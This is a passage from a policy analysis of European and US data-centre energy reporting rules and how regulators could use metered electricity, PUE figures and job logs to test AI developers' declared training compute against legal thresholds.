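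The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the next regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), puts Europe's estimated average PUE at 1.6 and the average achievable with the best current technology at 1.2. The draft had placeholder letters instead of numbers for WUE and for the Union's total data centre consumption in 2023, although both rounds of returns were complete. Officials often leave such gaps in drafts to fill later. A regulator should not apply an average from this data to a particular site. If an efficient AI data centre used 100 GWh with a true PUE of 1.2, a regulator who assumed 1.6 would estimate its IT energy at 62.5 GWh instead of 83.3 GWh, which is a quarter too low.

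The March draft also proposed automatic checks on the database's entry form, with warnings to help operators avoid common errors. Such checks could flag IT energy that exceeds total energy, or a figure a thousand times too large because someone confused kilowatt-hours with megawatt-hours. They are unlikely to detect deliberate under-reporting, because an operator that understates its total energy, IT energy and water use by 30 per cent leaves both PUE and WUE unchanged.

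### The 2026 rating scheme

The Commission plans to turn operators' reports into public labels like those on refrigerators. It hoped to present the scheme in the second quarter of 2026, but Techzine's *EU data center sustainability label delayed over nuclear controversy* reported that it was postponed amid a dispute over how to rate nuclear power. The text appeared on 21 September as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026).

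The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, then had two months to examine the new rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Either can object or extend the period by two more months. Otherwise, it would end in late November. Under the drafts, the rules would take effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, so mid-December 2026 was the earliest likely date. In early December, operators still had to follow the 2024 rules.

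*Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, summarises the July draft. The European database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, grading each site from A to G for PUE and WUE. The label would also show the site's energy sources, whether it supports new energy capacity, how flexibly it can use the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. These items do not include the site's total electricity use.

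The PUE grade would nevertheless help with a compute check, because it would be public for each named site. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), published with the March draft, defines grade A as a PUE of 1.15 or less and grade B as 1.15 to 1.25. A regulator who assumes 1.2 for a site with grade B will be wrong by about 4 per cent at most, provided the operator reported honestly. That is close to the 5 per cent used in the earlier error budget for a cooperative developer. The lowest grade, G, is less informative because it covers every PUE above 1.9.

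Linklaters reports that under the July draft, operators would measure IT energy at the racks. This is closer to the chips than measuring at the uninterruptible power supplies, and it excludes electricity lost in the cables between the two. The law firm expects the change to improve PUE values, but a lower IT energy figure makes PUE worse. If a site uses 120 GWh in total, of which 102 GWh leaves the power supplies and 100 GWh reaches the racks, its PUE is 1.18 when measured at the power supplies and 1.20 when measured at the racks. A regulator comparing returns from before and after the change should expect a small increase like this even if the computing stays the same.

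The new measuring points may be more useful to an investigator than the totals in the database. Once an operator has meters on every rack, a regulator with the power to request the meter records could distinguish an AI cluster from the rest of a building, even though the operator's return would still contain one yearly figure.

The March draft would also change which sites report and what they report. Sites below 500 kW and sites under construction could join voluntarily. An operator trying to hide computing capacity would not volunteer, but early entries could help a regulator track planned capacity. The draft would also remove the data traffic indicators, which would be a small loss for compute checks. Some operators had difficulty reporting these indicators, and the label would not use them.

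The scheme adds only limited verification. Under the March draft, national authorities have from the 15 May deadline until 15 August to check the returns before the database issues labels. They do not have to compare the returns with utility bills. The draft also allows "well-founded and reproducible assumptions and estimates" where there is no recognised way to measure or calculate a figure. Certification or auditing of the reported data is only an option for a later review, which Linklaters says is due by the end of 2028. EU law may therefore not require an independent audit of an operator's energy figures until at least 2029.

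The scheme would also not show what the computers do. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. A site with a PUE of 1.1 can get grade A even if its chips sit idle for half the year while drawing power. The Commission's consultants had proposed a fuller label, but Uptime Institute (2026) calculated that it would need up to 20 indicators that the database does not collect, and favoured something simpler. The 2028 review may consider IT performance indicators. If those measured the work AI chips do, they would be the first European indicators to come close to measuring training compute.

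### Planned performance standards

A separate law may set minimum efficiency standards for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation is open until 14 December 2026 and the Commission plans to publish a proposal in the second quarter of 2027. No legal text therefore existed in December 2026, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree on one before it became law. The Commission has contracted a group of consultants to carry out the supporting study, which runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal would come out well before the study ends.

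Performance standards could make the energy data more or less accurate. An operator that faces a penalty for a high PUE has a reason to measure carefully, but also a reason to overstate IT energy, which makes PUE look lower. Overstated IT energy would make a regulator overestimate the computing a site could have done, which is the safer error for the upper-bound test. A limit on PUE would give the regulator no information about workloads.

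New data centres may also open before new duties take effect. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported in November that a leaked draft agreement on this expansion was voluntary.

### Where Germany and Ireland go further

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in the version that took effect in November 2023, covers data centres from 300 kW instead of the EU's 500 kW. At 1.2 kW per chip, that lowers the cut-off from about 417 H100s to 250. Unlike the European rules, the Act also requires operators that provide services to other companies to tell each customer every year how much energy is attributable to it. An AI developer that rents computing in Germany should therefore have a supplier document that could support the energy figure in its own records. However, this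 information goes to the customer, and the public register doesn't connect it to a model. The governing coalition agreed in 2025 to cut the Act back to what EU law requires, so these provisions may not last.

Ireland has the advantage of independent figures on data centres' electricity use, which its Central Statistics Office publishes quarterly from network companies' meter readings. In 2024, data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity. The figures are national totals, but they show that a public body can collect readings for data centres without asking their operators. Officials could also compare the metered total with the total that operators reported to Brussels. A large difference could indicate missing returns, though on-site generation would explain part of it.

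Ireland's energy regulator also adopted a new connection policy in December 2025. It requires new data centres to have generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market and so must be metered, which should make it harder for a new power plant to go unrecorded, as xAI's turbines did.

### The energy figure in a model's documentation

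The AI Act's energy reporting rules apply to models instead of data centres. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Like the compute threshold, these requirements apply wherever the developer trained the model.

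Annex XI allows a developer that does not know the energy consumption to estimate it from the computational resources used. A developer that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s could multiply by the 10 GWh per 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier and report 8 GWh. If the true compute was 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the energy figure would be too low by the same factor of two, and the documentation would still look consistent.

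The Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, makes the documentation more specific. On its standard form, developers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the method used to obtain the figure. If a developer cannot estimate the energy because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied the necessary information, it may state what is missing. The method is the most useful item for a regulator because it should show whether the figure was measured or calculated. Not every developer uses the form. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, although the duties in the Act apply to both.

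The Commission could tighten this without a new act of Parliament. Article 53 empowers it to specify how developers measure and calculate compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It could require metered energy figures wherever a meter exists, and allow calculated figures only for older models or rented hardware whose owner will not share readings. It is less clear that this power over measurement methods would let the Commission require developers to name every site.

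### No rule connects the model to the site

Neither set of rules requires anyone to link a model's documentation to the returns of the data centres where it was trained. Annex XI does not require the location of the training or the name of the data centre's operator, and operators do not have to list customers or models in their returns. A model's energy figure also covers one project over some months, while a site's return covers all its computing over a calendar year.

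The Commission can obtain both sets of information. Its energy department runs the data centre database, and the AI Office is part of its digital department. The 2024 regulation gives the Commission access to individual returns but requires it to keep them confidential, and whether the AI Office may use them is a separate legal question. The office would also have to ask the developer where it trained the model before it could find the right return. The AI Act lets the Commission request additional information from a developer when it needs this to assess compliance, so it could link the two sets of information case by case.

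Comparing the energy a developer documents for a training run with the site's annual total would catch only crude errors. Suppose a developer documents 6 GWh for a run that used 12 GWh, at a site that reported 150 GWh for the year. Both figures fit within the site's total. The regulator would see a contradiction only if the developer claimed more energy than the site had used, but a developer trying to stay under the threshold would claim less. Dates and metered energy for the run would make the comparison much stronger, especially with hourly records from the utility.

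The AI Act applies to any general-purpose model placed on the European market, but the data centre database covers only sites in the Union. Most of the largest known AI training sites are in the United States. For a model trained there, the Commission may have a figure for the model's energy use but no report from the site in the European database to compare it with.

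## United States reporting rules for data centres

The United States has no equivalent of Europe's yearly report on individual data centres. In late 2026 the federal government proposed a survey of data centre operators and passed a law that changes what electricity utilities report. Until those changes take effect, a regulator has to combine disclosures made under state laws with air pollution records, most of which cover only part of a site's energy use.

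### What the federal government collected before 2026

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects its regular figures on electricity sales from utilities. It also surveys households, commercial buildings and factories directly, but only every few years. Utilities file Form EIA-861 every year, and a sample of them file a shorter version, Form EIA-861M, every month. A notice about EIA's electricity surveys (EIA, 2025) divides monthly sales into four classes: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. Most data centres are in the commercial class, along with offices, shops and hospitals. A utility that sold 876 GWh to a 100 MW data centre would add it to the commercial total, and readers of the form could not distinguish it from sales to other commercial customers.

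The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has better records of power plants than of data centres. The owner of a plant of 1 MW or more must report it on Form EIA-860 if the site is connected to the grid, and Form EIA-923 collects data on the fuel burned and electricity generated. A data centre's permanent gas plant should therefore appear by name in federal data, even though the data centre's consumption does not. These records could cover some of the electricity that utility meters miss, but not electricity from a plant with no grid connection.

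National figures for data centre electricity consumption come from models. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives about 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, not counting cryptocurrency. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated this figure starting from the number of servers sold and the power each is likely to draw. The method is reasonable for a national total, but it doesn't produce a figure for an individual developer that a regulator could compare with that developer's declaration.

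*Information is Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the effects of the lack of data on data centres' electricity use. Grid operators have to plan conservatively, which raises prices, and researchers have to estimate consumption from too few measurements. Their estimates of the electricity a language model uses to answer one query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. ARI wants Congress to make the Energy Information Administration (EIA) collect standard, mandatory reports that break down each facility's consumption. For checking training compute, the most important breakdown would be between IT equipment and cooling.

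### The 2026 pilots

On 25 March 2026, the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centre energy use (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It sent an online questionnaire to companies in the two states and interviewed those around the capital in person. The studies covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

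Two weeks later, EIA (2026) gave more detail in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The questions covered annual electricity consumption, PUE, the type of data centre, its floor area and year of construction, and power generated on site. Dividing total consumption by PUE gives IT energy. The question about on-site generation covers power that utility meters miss.

However, the pilots could not produce a complete record of any region. Each company had to report on only one data centre, so an operator with twenty sites in Texas could choose which one to describe. To save respondents' time, the EIA also asked only some of the questions in each location. The agency said the answers would not be official statistics and that it would use them mainly to improve its questionnaire. It planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both sets by 30 September.

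In a March letter to the EIA, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren requested mandatory annual reports from data centres and other large electricity users, including their hourly, annual and peak consumption and the prices they paid. The senator wanted to check whether seven technology companies were keeping their 4 March pledge to pay for the power supplies and grid upgrades they needed.

A regulator could use a site's peak demand to test compute declarations, even without hourly data. Suppose a site with H100s uses 80 GWh a year and its demand never exceeds 10 MW. A 90-day run there can have used at most 21.6 GWh. Under the cautious assumptions of the upper-bound test, a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 25 GWh, so the regulator can rule out a run of that size within 90 days. The yearly total alone would not rule it out, because 80 GWh is more than the run needs.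 The EIA's letter mentions annual consumption but not peak demand.

### Form EIA-872

On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed a national survey that would send a new form, EIA-872, to every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency, in its Federal Register notice, estimates that 1,400 respondents would each file once a year. Completing the forms would take 12,200 hours in total and cost about $1.16 million, or 8.7 hours and $827 per response. That suggests a fairly short questionnaire with yearly figures, although the notice does not list the questions.

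According to 商傳媒, which drew on an American summary of the notice, a facility can be a building, a clearly separate part of one, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. A facility includes the equipment that powers and cools its servers. A regulator could read the campus total directly from the American form, unlike from Europe's separate returns, but might not be able to tell which building contained the AI chips.

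The November notice does not settle whether filing would be mandatory. The EIA seems to intend it to be, since its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Warren in April that the pilots were a step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey". But Voltgrid News found no statement in the notice that operators would have to respond. The new survey would also be part of the EIA's programme on energy use in commercial buildings, whose main questionnaire has been voluntary for building owners and mandatory only for their energy suppliers. Mandatory filing seems likely, but operators will not know for certain until the agency issues the final form, which by law must state whether they have to respond.

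A voluntary survey would be nearly useless for detecting false declarations. An operator hiding a large training run could ignore it, and a regulator could not treat that as suspicious if hundreds of others had ignored it too. If the survey is mandatory, operators that fail to respond can face daily fines. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information is a crime whether the survey is mandatory or voluntary, so an operator that does respond has a good reason to be truthful.

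The 1 MW cut-off is twice the European one, but it suits American AI laws quite well. A site just below it, using GB200 chips and 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so it would need more than two and a half years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Only one of the 600 kW racks described earlier would fit under the cut-off, and it would need about 19 months to reach that threshold. The cut-off is less suitable for checking models sold in Europe, because the GB200 site would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months.

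The survey should also cover some sites before they fill up. Because the cut-off is based on design capacity, the owner of a building designed for 20 MW would have to file even if the building held only 600 kW of servers. A regulator could then see where a developer had room to expand. PJM's planned register, which starts at 50 MW, would not include that building.

Under the upper-bound test, a site's yearly electricity total can rule out a training run at the American threshold on H100s only if it is below about 25 GWh, an average of 2.8 MW. The test would therefore clear only some of the smallest sites in the survey. The limit is lower for newer chips. Other figures on the form, especially PUE, chip type and on-site power generation, might help with larger sites, but the EIA has not yet announced whether it will ask for them nationally.

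The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover the previous year, so electricity used by a training run that started in January 2027 would first be reported in 2028. The schedule is tight because the public can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027, and the White House's budget office must then approve the form. The EIA plans to publish only combined figures because of a law on statistical confidentiality. That law may also prevent it from giving individual forms to a safety regulator.

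### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, signed in December 2026, may provide figures from the utilities as well, though it is mainly about speeding up permits for infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill introduced on 30 September, which covered environmental reviews, water permits, electricity transmission and historic preservation. A later amendment, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), proposed replacing the text of H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill, with its own.

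Congress passed the Act on 1 December, according to 商傳媒, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) gives the signing date as 3 December. The reporting duty works through an existing form, Form 861, which the EIA has to change so that its regular electricity statistics include computing sites.

Form 861 may be more valuable for a compute check than the EIA's own survey, because utilities fill it in from their billing records. Utilities also already have to file it every year, so the EIA does not have to build a list of data centre operators before it can start.

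The new version of the form will determine how useful the figures are. If it lists each computing site separately, a regulator could see how much electricity the utility sold to each one. If it only adds computing sites as a fifth class of customer, it would show one total for all the sites a utility serves. In Northern Virginia, that total would combine many operators. But because the EIA publishes the annual form's data for each utility, the total for a rural utility with a single AI campus would in effect be that campus's consumption.

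The two federal forms would be a much stronger check if used together. Suppose an operator reports 300 GWh on Form EIA-872 and its utility reports selling the site 210 GWh. The other 90 GWh should have come from on-site generators, and their output will be on Form EIA-923 if the plant is large enough to report there. If the operator instead reported 150 GWh, less than its utility had sold it, the regulator would have clear grounds for asking why. No American data source has allowed this comparison for data centres in general. The comparison requires site-level figures and the same definition of a site on both forms, and neither is certain.

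The definition may soon change for some purposes. The Act contains rules to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Johnson (2026) reported in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, on the day the Act was signed. The bill would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services from those rules. The House of Representatives was expected to vote on 8 December, so the bill was not law at the start of that month.

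The wording could cover far more than telephone exchanges. In an analysis that Johnson quotes, Earthjustice warned that the wording might exempt all cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, as well as companies that run AI models for customers, such as the providers of ChatGPT and Claude. Earthjustice called the effect uncertain.

Johnson describes S. 5848 as changing who pays for the grid, not who reports. The bill would narrow Form 861 only if the reporting duty relies on the same definition of a data centre. If it does, the effect on a compute check could be serious. A site built only for training provides no communications service and would probably stay in the statistics. But a large cloud site that trained a model for three months and served customers for the other nine could argue that it mainly provides an exempt service. The utility would then leave the site out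 for the whole year, including the months of training.

Rules on electricity costs may produce some useful records, because a utility that charges data centres special rates has to identify which customers are data centres and measure their use separately. Those records would exist whatever the Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts on its form, but a regulator would need the power to request them.

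### State laws on energy and water

States began to require disclosure before the federal government did. New Jersey's law is the most useful for checking AI training compute because it requires data centres to report energy and water use twice a year. Europe's reporting scheme and the proposed federal survey also cover energy use, but only as annual totals.

Half-yearly figures would let the upper-bound test clear more sites. A site with H100s that draws a steady 5 MW uses 44 GWh a year. This is well above the 25 GWh that an extremely efficient run at the American threshold would need, so the regulator cannot clear the site from its yearly total. A half-yearly report would show 22 GWh, which is low enough to clear it. Half-yearly reports could clear sites that average up to about 5.6 MW, twice the limit for yearly totals. However, the run has to fall entirely within one reporting period.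 If it started in May and ended in August, the regulator would have to add two reports together, which would give the yearly total again.

The regulator could also compare a site's water use per kilowatt-hour with the figures in that site's earlier reports. At a site with evaporative cooling, a sudden rise might mean that the operator understated its energy use.

In 2026, California passed two laws on data centres' water use, AB 2619 and AB 2469. Like other water records, reports under these laws could show that a site with evaporative cooling was busier than its operator admitted, but they could not rule out wrongdoing by a developer.

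California has a better source of energy data in an older law not written for data centres. Its building benchmarking programme requires owners of most large commercial buildings to report a year's energy use, and the state publishes figures for individual buildings. Utilities must give owners the consumption data they need. The programme's main weakness is that it covers only buildings with at least 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) of floor area. AI equipment is so dense that floor area is a poor guide to computing power. A hundred GB200 racks drawing 120 kW each would fit easily in a smaller building and, using 16-bit numbers, would reach the American compute threshold in a little over five months.

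Texas collects information earlier in a site's life. Its 2025 law on large electricity users, SB 6, applies to new connections of 75 MW or more. Customers must disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state and provide information about backup generators. The first disclosure helps a regulator avoid counting the same planned data centre twice. The second shows how much power the site could produce when its utility meter reads zero, as happened at many Virginia data centres in July 2026. Neither disclosure measures consumption. Even if a regulator treated 75 MW as the site's maximum demand, the site could use 162 GWh in 90 days, far too much for the upper-bound test.

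Texas requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the state and report their location, owner and electricity demand. A similar register could cover AI data centres, but officials would have to decide which register applied to a mine that replaced its equipment with AI chips, as several mining companies have already done.

Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires regulators to put data centres and cryptocurrency mines above 20 MW in their own class of customer, so that households do not pay for connecting these sites to the grid. Privately owned utilities therefore need to know which customers belong in the class and how much electricity they use. The resulting figures are class totals, but the utility, not the operator, holds the site-level readings behind them. A revised Form 861 would have the same advantage nationally.

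These laws leave large gaps. A developer can choose where to train, and an operator with sites in several states may report half-yearly energy use in one and nothing in another. A national check that relied on reports from New Jersey and California would miss Northern Virginia and much of the country's other capacity. The state laws are more useful as evidence that operators can supply the figures without great difficulty. An operator that already calculates its energy use for New Jersey every six months would struggle to argue that the same report is an unreasonable burden elsewhere.

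### Emissions reporting

The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program generally requires a facility that burns fuel to report if its own emissions reach the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Electricity bought from the grid does not count towards this cut-off, and facilities do not report it. The EPA checks the reports electronically and publishes the results for each facility.

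A 100 MW data centre that takes all its power from the grid can therefore be absent from the programme, even if it has diesel backup generators, because the rules exclude emergency generators. For a site with its own gas turbines, the annual cut-off of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide corresponds to burning enough gas to release about 139 GWh of heat. Simple-cycle turbines would turn that into 42 to 53 GWh of electricity, an average of 5 to 6 MW over the year. A plant just under the cut-off could therefore power four or five training runs a year at the European threshold on H100s, or one at the American threshold on GB200s using 8-bit numbers.

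The programme also excludes portable equipment, though a machine generally stops counting as portable once it or a replacement has been in the same place for more than twelve months. This exclusion could lead to disputes like the one over xAI's trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven. It would not apply to the permanent plant that xAI proposed there, whose permitted emissions of about 6 million tons a year are more than 200 times the cut-off.

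In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending the reporting duty for most kinds of facility, including power plants and other sites that burn fuel. A compute check would lose little information about large power plants that sell electricity, because they already send the EPA hourly data under other rules. It would lose more about a medium-sized gas plant that served only one data centre, because such a plant might be exempt from those rules. A regulator planning a long-term check should therefore prefer the fuel supplier's invoices and the EIA's power plant forms to the EPA's reporting programme.

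Air permits can also help a regulator estimate how large a site is. Virginia's environmental regulator publishes the permits it issues for data centres' generators, site by site. Operators usually install enough backup power to run the whole building, plus some spares. If a permit lists forty diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, the site probably cannot draw much more than 100 MW. The permits provide this rough maximum even for sites that appear in no energy database, though they do not measure consumption. The maximum no longer holds if the operator later adds gas turbines or leaves part of the computing without backup. Some AI developers may be willing to go without backup because training can restart from a saved copy.

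California's SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies to disclose their emissions if they do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion, wherever their headquarters and data centres are. Starting in 2026, they must disclose emissions from their own fuel and purchased electricity, and starting in 2027, those of their suppliers and customers. An outside firm must examine the figures, lightly at first and more thoroughly from 2030. Fines can reach $500,000 a year.

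The law's main advantage is this outside audit, because auditors can compare a company's electricity figures with its bills. But companies report emissions for the company as a whole. A large technology company might use 30 TWh of electricity a year. If its auditor accepted an error of 5 per cent, the company could leave out 1.5 TWh, enough for fifteen training runs at the American threshold on H100s. Renewable energy certificates also make reported emissions a poor guide to electricity use, unless the company also discloses its grid-based emissions.

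When a developer trains AI in its own data centres, the emissions are counted with those from its fuel and purchased electricity. When it rents a cloud company's computers, they are counted as a supplier's emissions, which companies usually estimate from spending or averages. The largest AI developers do both, so moving a training run from one to the other could change the category in which its electricity appears without changing the amount of computing.

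California's AI safety law, SB 53, and its emissions reporting law, SB 253, have different revenue thresholds. The heaviest duties in SB 53 start at revenue of $500 million. A developer with revenue of $700 million would have to meet them but would not have to report emissions under SB 253. A regulator who wanted to test that developer's compute declaration would need a report tied to the data centre, regardless of the developer's revenue.

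### How the rules compare

The table leaves out laws that require only water figures. It shows Form EIA-861 as the new Act would change it and Form EIA-872 as proposed.

| Rule | Site-level detail | Frequency | Audit and penalties | Usefulness for the upper-bound test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-861 | Depends on the new form, which may show only a total for each utility | Yearly | Utilities file from billing records; federal fines | High for small sites if they appear separately, but on-site generation is missing |
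| Form EIA-872 | One return for each site or campus from 1 MW | Yearly | Operators file their own figures; fines for not filing only if it is mandatory | Can rule out a run at the American threshold on H100s at sites averaging under about 2.8 MW |
| New Jersey's energy and water reports | Energy and water use of each data centre | Twice a year | Operators supply the figures; a regulator could check them against utility bills | Extends the limit to about 5.6 MW if the run falls within one reporting period |
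| California's building benchmarking | Energy use of each large building | Yearly | Owners file, with data from utilities; fines | Similar to Form EIA-872, but misses small buildings with dense AI equipment |
| Texas SB 6 | Planned demand and backup generators from 75 MW | When a site applies to connect | Disclosure is part of the connection process | Very low, because capacity at these sites is far above the limit |
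| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Emissions from fuel burned at each facility above the cut-off | Yearly | The EPA checks reports electronically; Clean Air Act fines | Low alone, but can supply on-site generation missing from a utility's records |
| California SB 253 | None, because figures cover the whole company | Yearly | Outside examination; fines of up to $500,000 a year | Very low |

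## Matching energy reports to training runs

No law described so far requires an operator to report which models its electricity was used to train. To test a developer's compute declaration, a regulator therefore has to estimate how much electricity the declared compute would have used and compare that with the operator's metered use.

### The matching procedure

Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, on H100s using 16-bit numbers. With the formula given earlier, the regulator calculates that the run should have used about 8 GWh, including cooling, at 40 per cent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2.

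The regulator then asks where and when the run took place. The developer names one site and says that training lasted from 1 to 31 March. The site has no generators of its own, and the utility's records show that it used 14.9 GWh in those 31 days, an average of 20 MW. The declared run was therefore possible, but so was a much larger one, because 14.9 GWh is well above the 2.5 GWh that an extremely efficient run at the threshold would need.

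The next step is to subtract the operator's other declared computing. If serving customers took 4 GWh, 2.9 GWh is left unexplained. At the same conversion rate, that energy could have supported another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take the run over the threshold.

The leftover energy is a reason to ask for job logs, but it doesn't show that the developer lied. A 16 per cent error in the conversion would account for 1.3 GWh of it, and small experiments could easily account for the rest. On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Its log normally shows who started each job, how many chips it used, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished. Multiplying a job's chip-hours by the power per chip gives the energy it used, and the total for all jobs should come close to the metered total.

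If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's billing records also contain much of this information. Heim and colleagues consider those records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A developer that owns its computers also controls the logs, so the regulator would need to check them against something the developer does not control.

*Coca4ai* (Gay, Bilinski and Ligozat, 2024) compared job records with meter readings on a research cluster of 12 servers and 32 older Nvidia chips. For 20 days in November 2023, software recorded how much power the chips and processors used for each job, while meters on the power cables measured whole servers. The software readings, multiplied by a constant, matched the meter readings to within 16 per cent on average.

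The software readings add up to 152 kWh and the external readings to 569 kWh, so a regulator who relied on the software alone would have missed nearly three quarters of the electricity. The ratio between external and software readings ranged from 3.0 for completed jobs to 4.7 for jobs that ran out of time. AI chips use a much larger share of the power in a modern training server, so the correction should be smaller there, but the regulator would still have to measure it at each site.

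### Nuclear safeguards and tax audits

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do similar arithmetic with plutonium and uranium. A plant's opening stock, plus what it receives, minus what it ships out, should equal its closing stock. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for" and compare it with the expected measurement error.

The method works less well at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

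Energy accounts suffer more from the same weakness, because compute can be estimated from electricity use much less accurately than plutonium can be weighed. Their one advantage is that a data centre stores very little electricity, so a regulator with hourly meter readings can balance the accounts every hour without stopping operations to take stock.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also takes the IAEA as a model and argues that monitoring equipment for AI should reveal tampering, even if it cannot prevent it. The same standard would suit meters and job logs. For example, seals on a submeter would give a regulator more confidence in the readings without new technology.

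Tax audits are a better model for deciding whom to check. A tax authority automatically compares returns with reports from employers and banks, then audits only some of those that don't match and a few chosen at random. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1 per cent of income when an employer reports it and withholds the tax, but about 55 per cent when nobody else reports it. Companies may likewise make more honest declarations from the start if a utility's records could contradict them.

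A safety regulator could run the first steps of the procedure for every declared model, since those steps need only a few figures. It could request job logs only for declarations just below a threshold, sites with a lot of unexplained energy use, and a small random sample. Without the random sample, a developer could learn which patterns attract attention and avoid them.

### Two sites compared

A site that averages 5 MW uses about 44 GWh a year. On H100s, a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 100 GWh. Even if the conversion is off by 30 per cent, the run needs at least 70 GWh, so the site cannot have trained such a model within the year. The conclusion also holds for the upper-bound test's minimum of 49 GWh for 16-bit numbers, but not for its minimum of 25 GWh for 8-bit numbers. It is also less certain for newer chips, which use less energy per operation.

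A site that averages 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. An error of 30 per cent is 263 GWh, enough to hide more than two and a half runs at the American threshold. One such run uses 11 per cent of the site's electricity, so its omission would stand out only if the conversion error were smaller than that. In the earlier error budget, the best case was 16 per cent, with a cooperative developer.

The table extends the comparison to larger sites and shorter periods. Where the last column is below 1, an undeclared run would be larger than the error, provided the run fell entirely within the period and the operator had declared all its other computing correctly.

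| Average power | Period | Electricity used | 30 per cent of it | H100 runs of 10^26 FLOP that fit in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | One year | 44 GWh | 13 GWh | 0.1 |
| 100 MW | One year | 876 GWh | 263 GWh | 2.6 |
| 100 MW | 90 days | 216 GWh | 65 GWh | 0.6 |
| 1 GW | One year | 8,760 GWh | 2,628 GWh | 26 |
| 1 GW | 90 days | 2,160 GWh | 648 GWh | 6.5 |
| 1 GW | 5 days | 120 GWh | 36 GWh | 0.4 |

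Frontier developers' sites, such as xAI's in Memphis, belong in the lower rows of the table. Annual energy totals cannot show whether the operators of these sites left out a run. These developers openly train models above both thresholds, so a regulator mostly needs to know whether they have declared every such model. To check this, it needs metered energy data for particular jobs over particular days.

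Annual totals are more useful for a university or a small company with one modest site, which can use them to show that it stayed below the American threshold without disclosing its logs. They help less with the European threshold, because the 5 MW site has enough electricity for more than four runs of 10^25 FLOP a year on H100s.

### What annual totals mix together

The 100 MW site's 876 GWh could have powered eight training runs at the American threshold, or it could all have gone to answering customers' queries. Total energy would be the same in both cases, and PUE and water use might be too.

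Developers also use a lot of compute that doesn't go into a finished model. Before a large run, they train many small models to compare designs. During the run, hardware faults can force them to return to a saved copy and repeat several days of work. Some runs fail completely, and the site's electricity total still includes the power they used, even though developers need not declare the compute.

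It is hard to say how much of frontier developers' electricity goes to jobs that don't finish. On the small cluster that Gay and colleagues monitored, only 40 per cent of the electricity went to jobs that finished. Just 17 jobs that the scheduler stopped at their time limit used 41 per cent, while failed jobs used 13 per cent and cancelled ones 5 per cent. Researchers used that cluster for prototypes and small experiments, so its share of unfinished work is probably far higher than that of a company spending millions of dollars on one run. Still, a regulator cannot assume that a frontier developer's share is small.

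Generating synthetic data is physically inference, but the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the new model's declared training compute. Even a perfect method of separating training from inference would therefore wrongly count this electricity as inference. It can only be matched to the new model using the job logs or information from the developer.

Kimpson and colleagues used their A100 measurements to calculate how much undeclared computing an energy total could conceal. They express the answer as a share of the computing a chip could do at full speed in the declared number format:

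hidden share = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation + idle-power allowance

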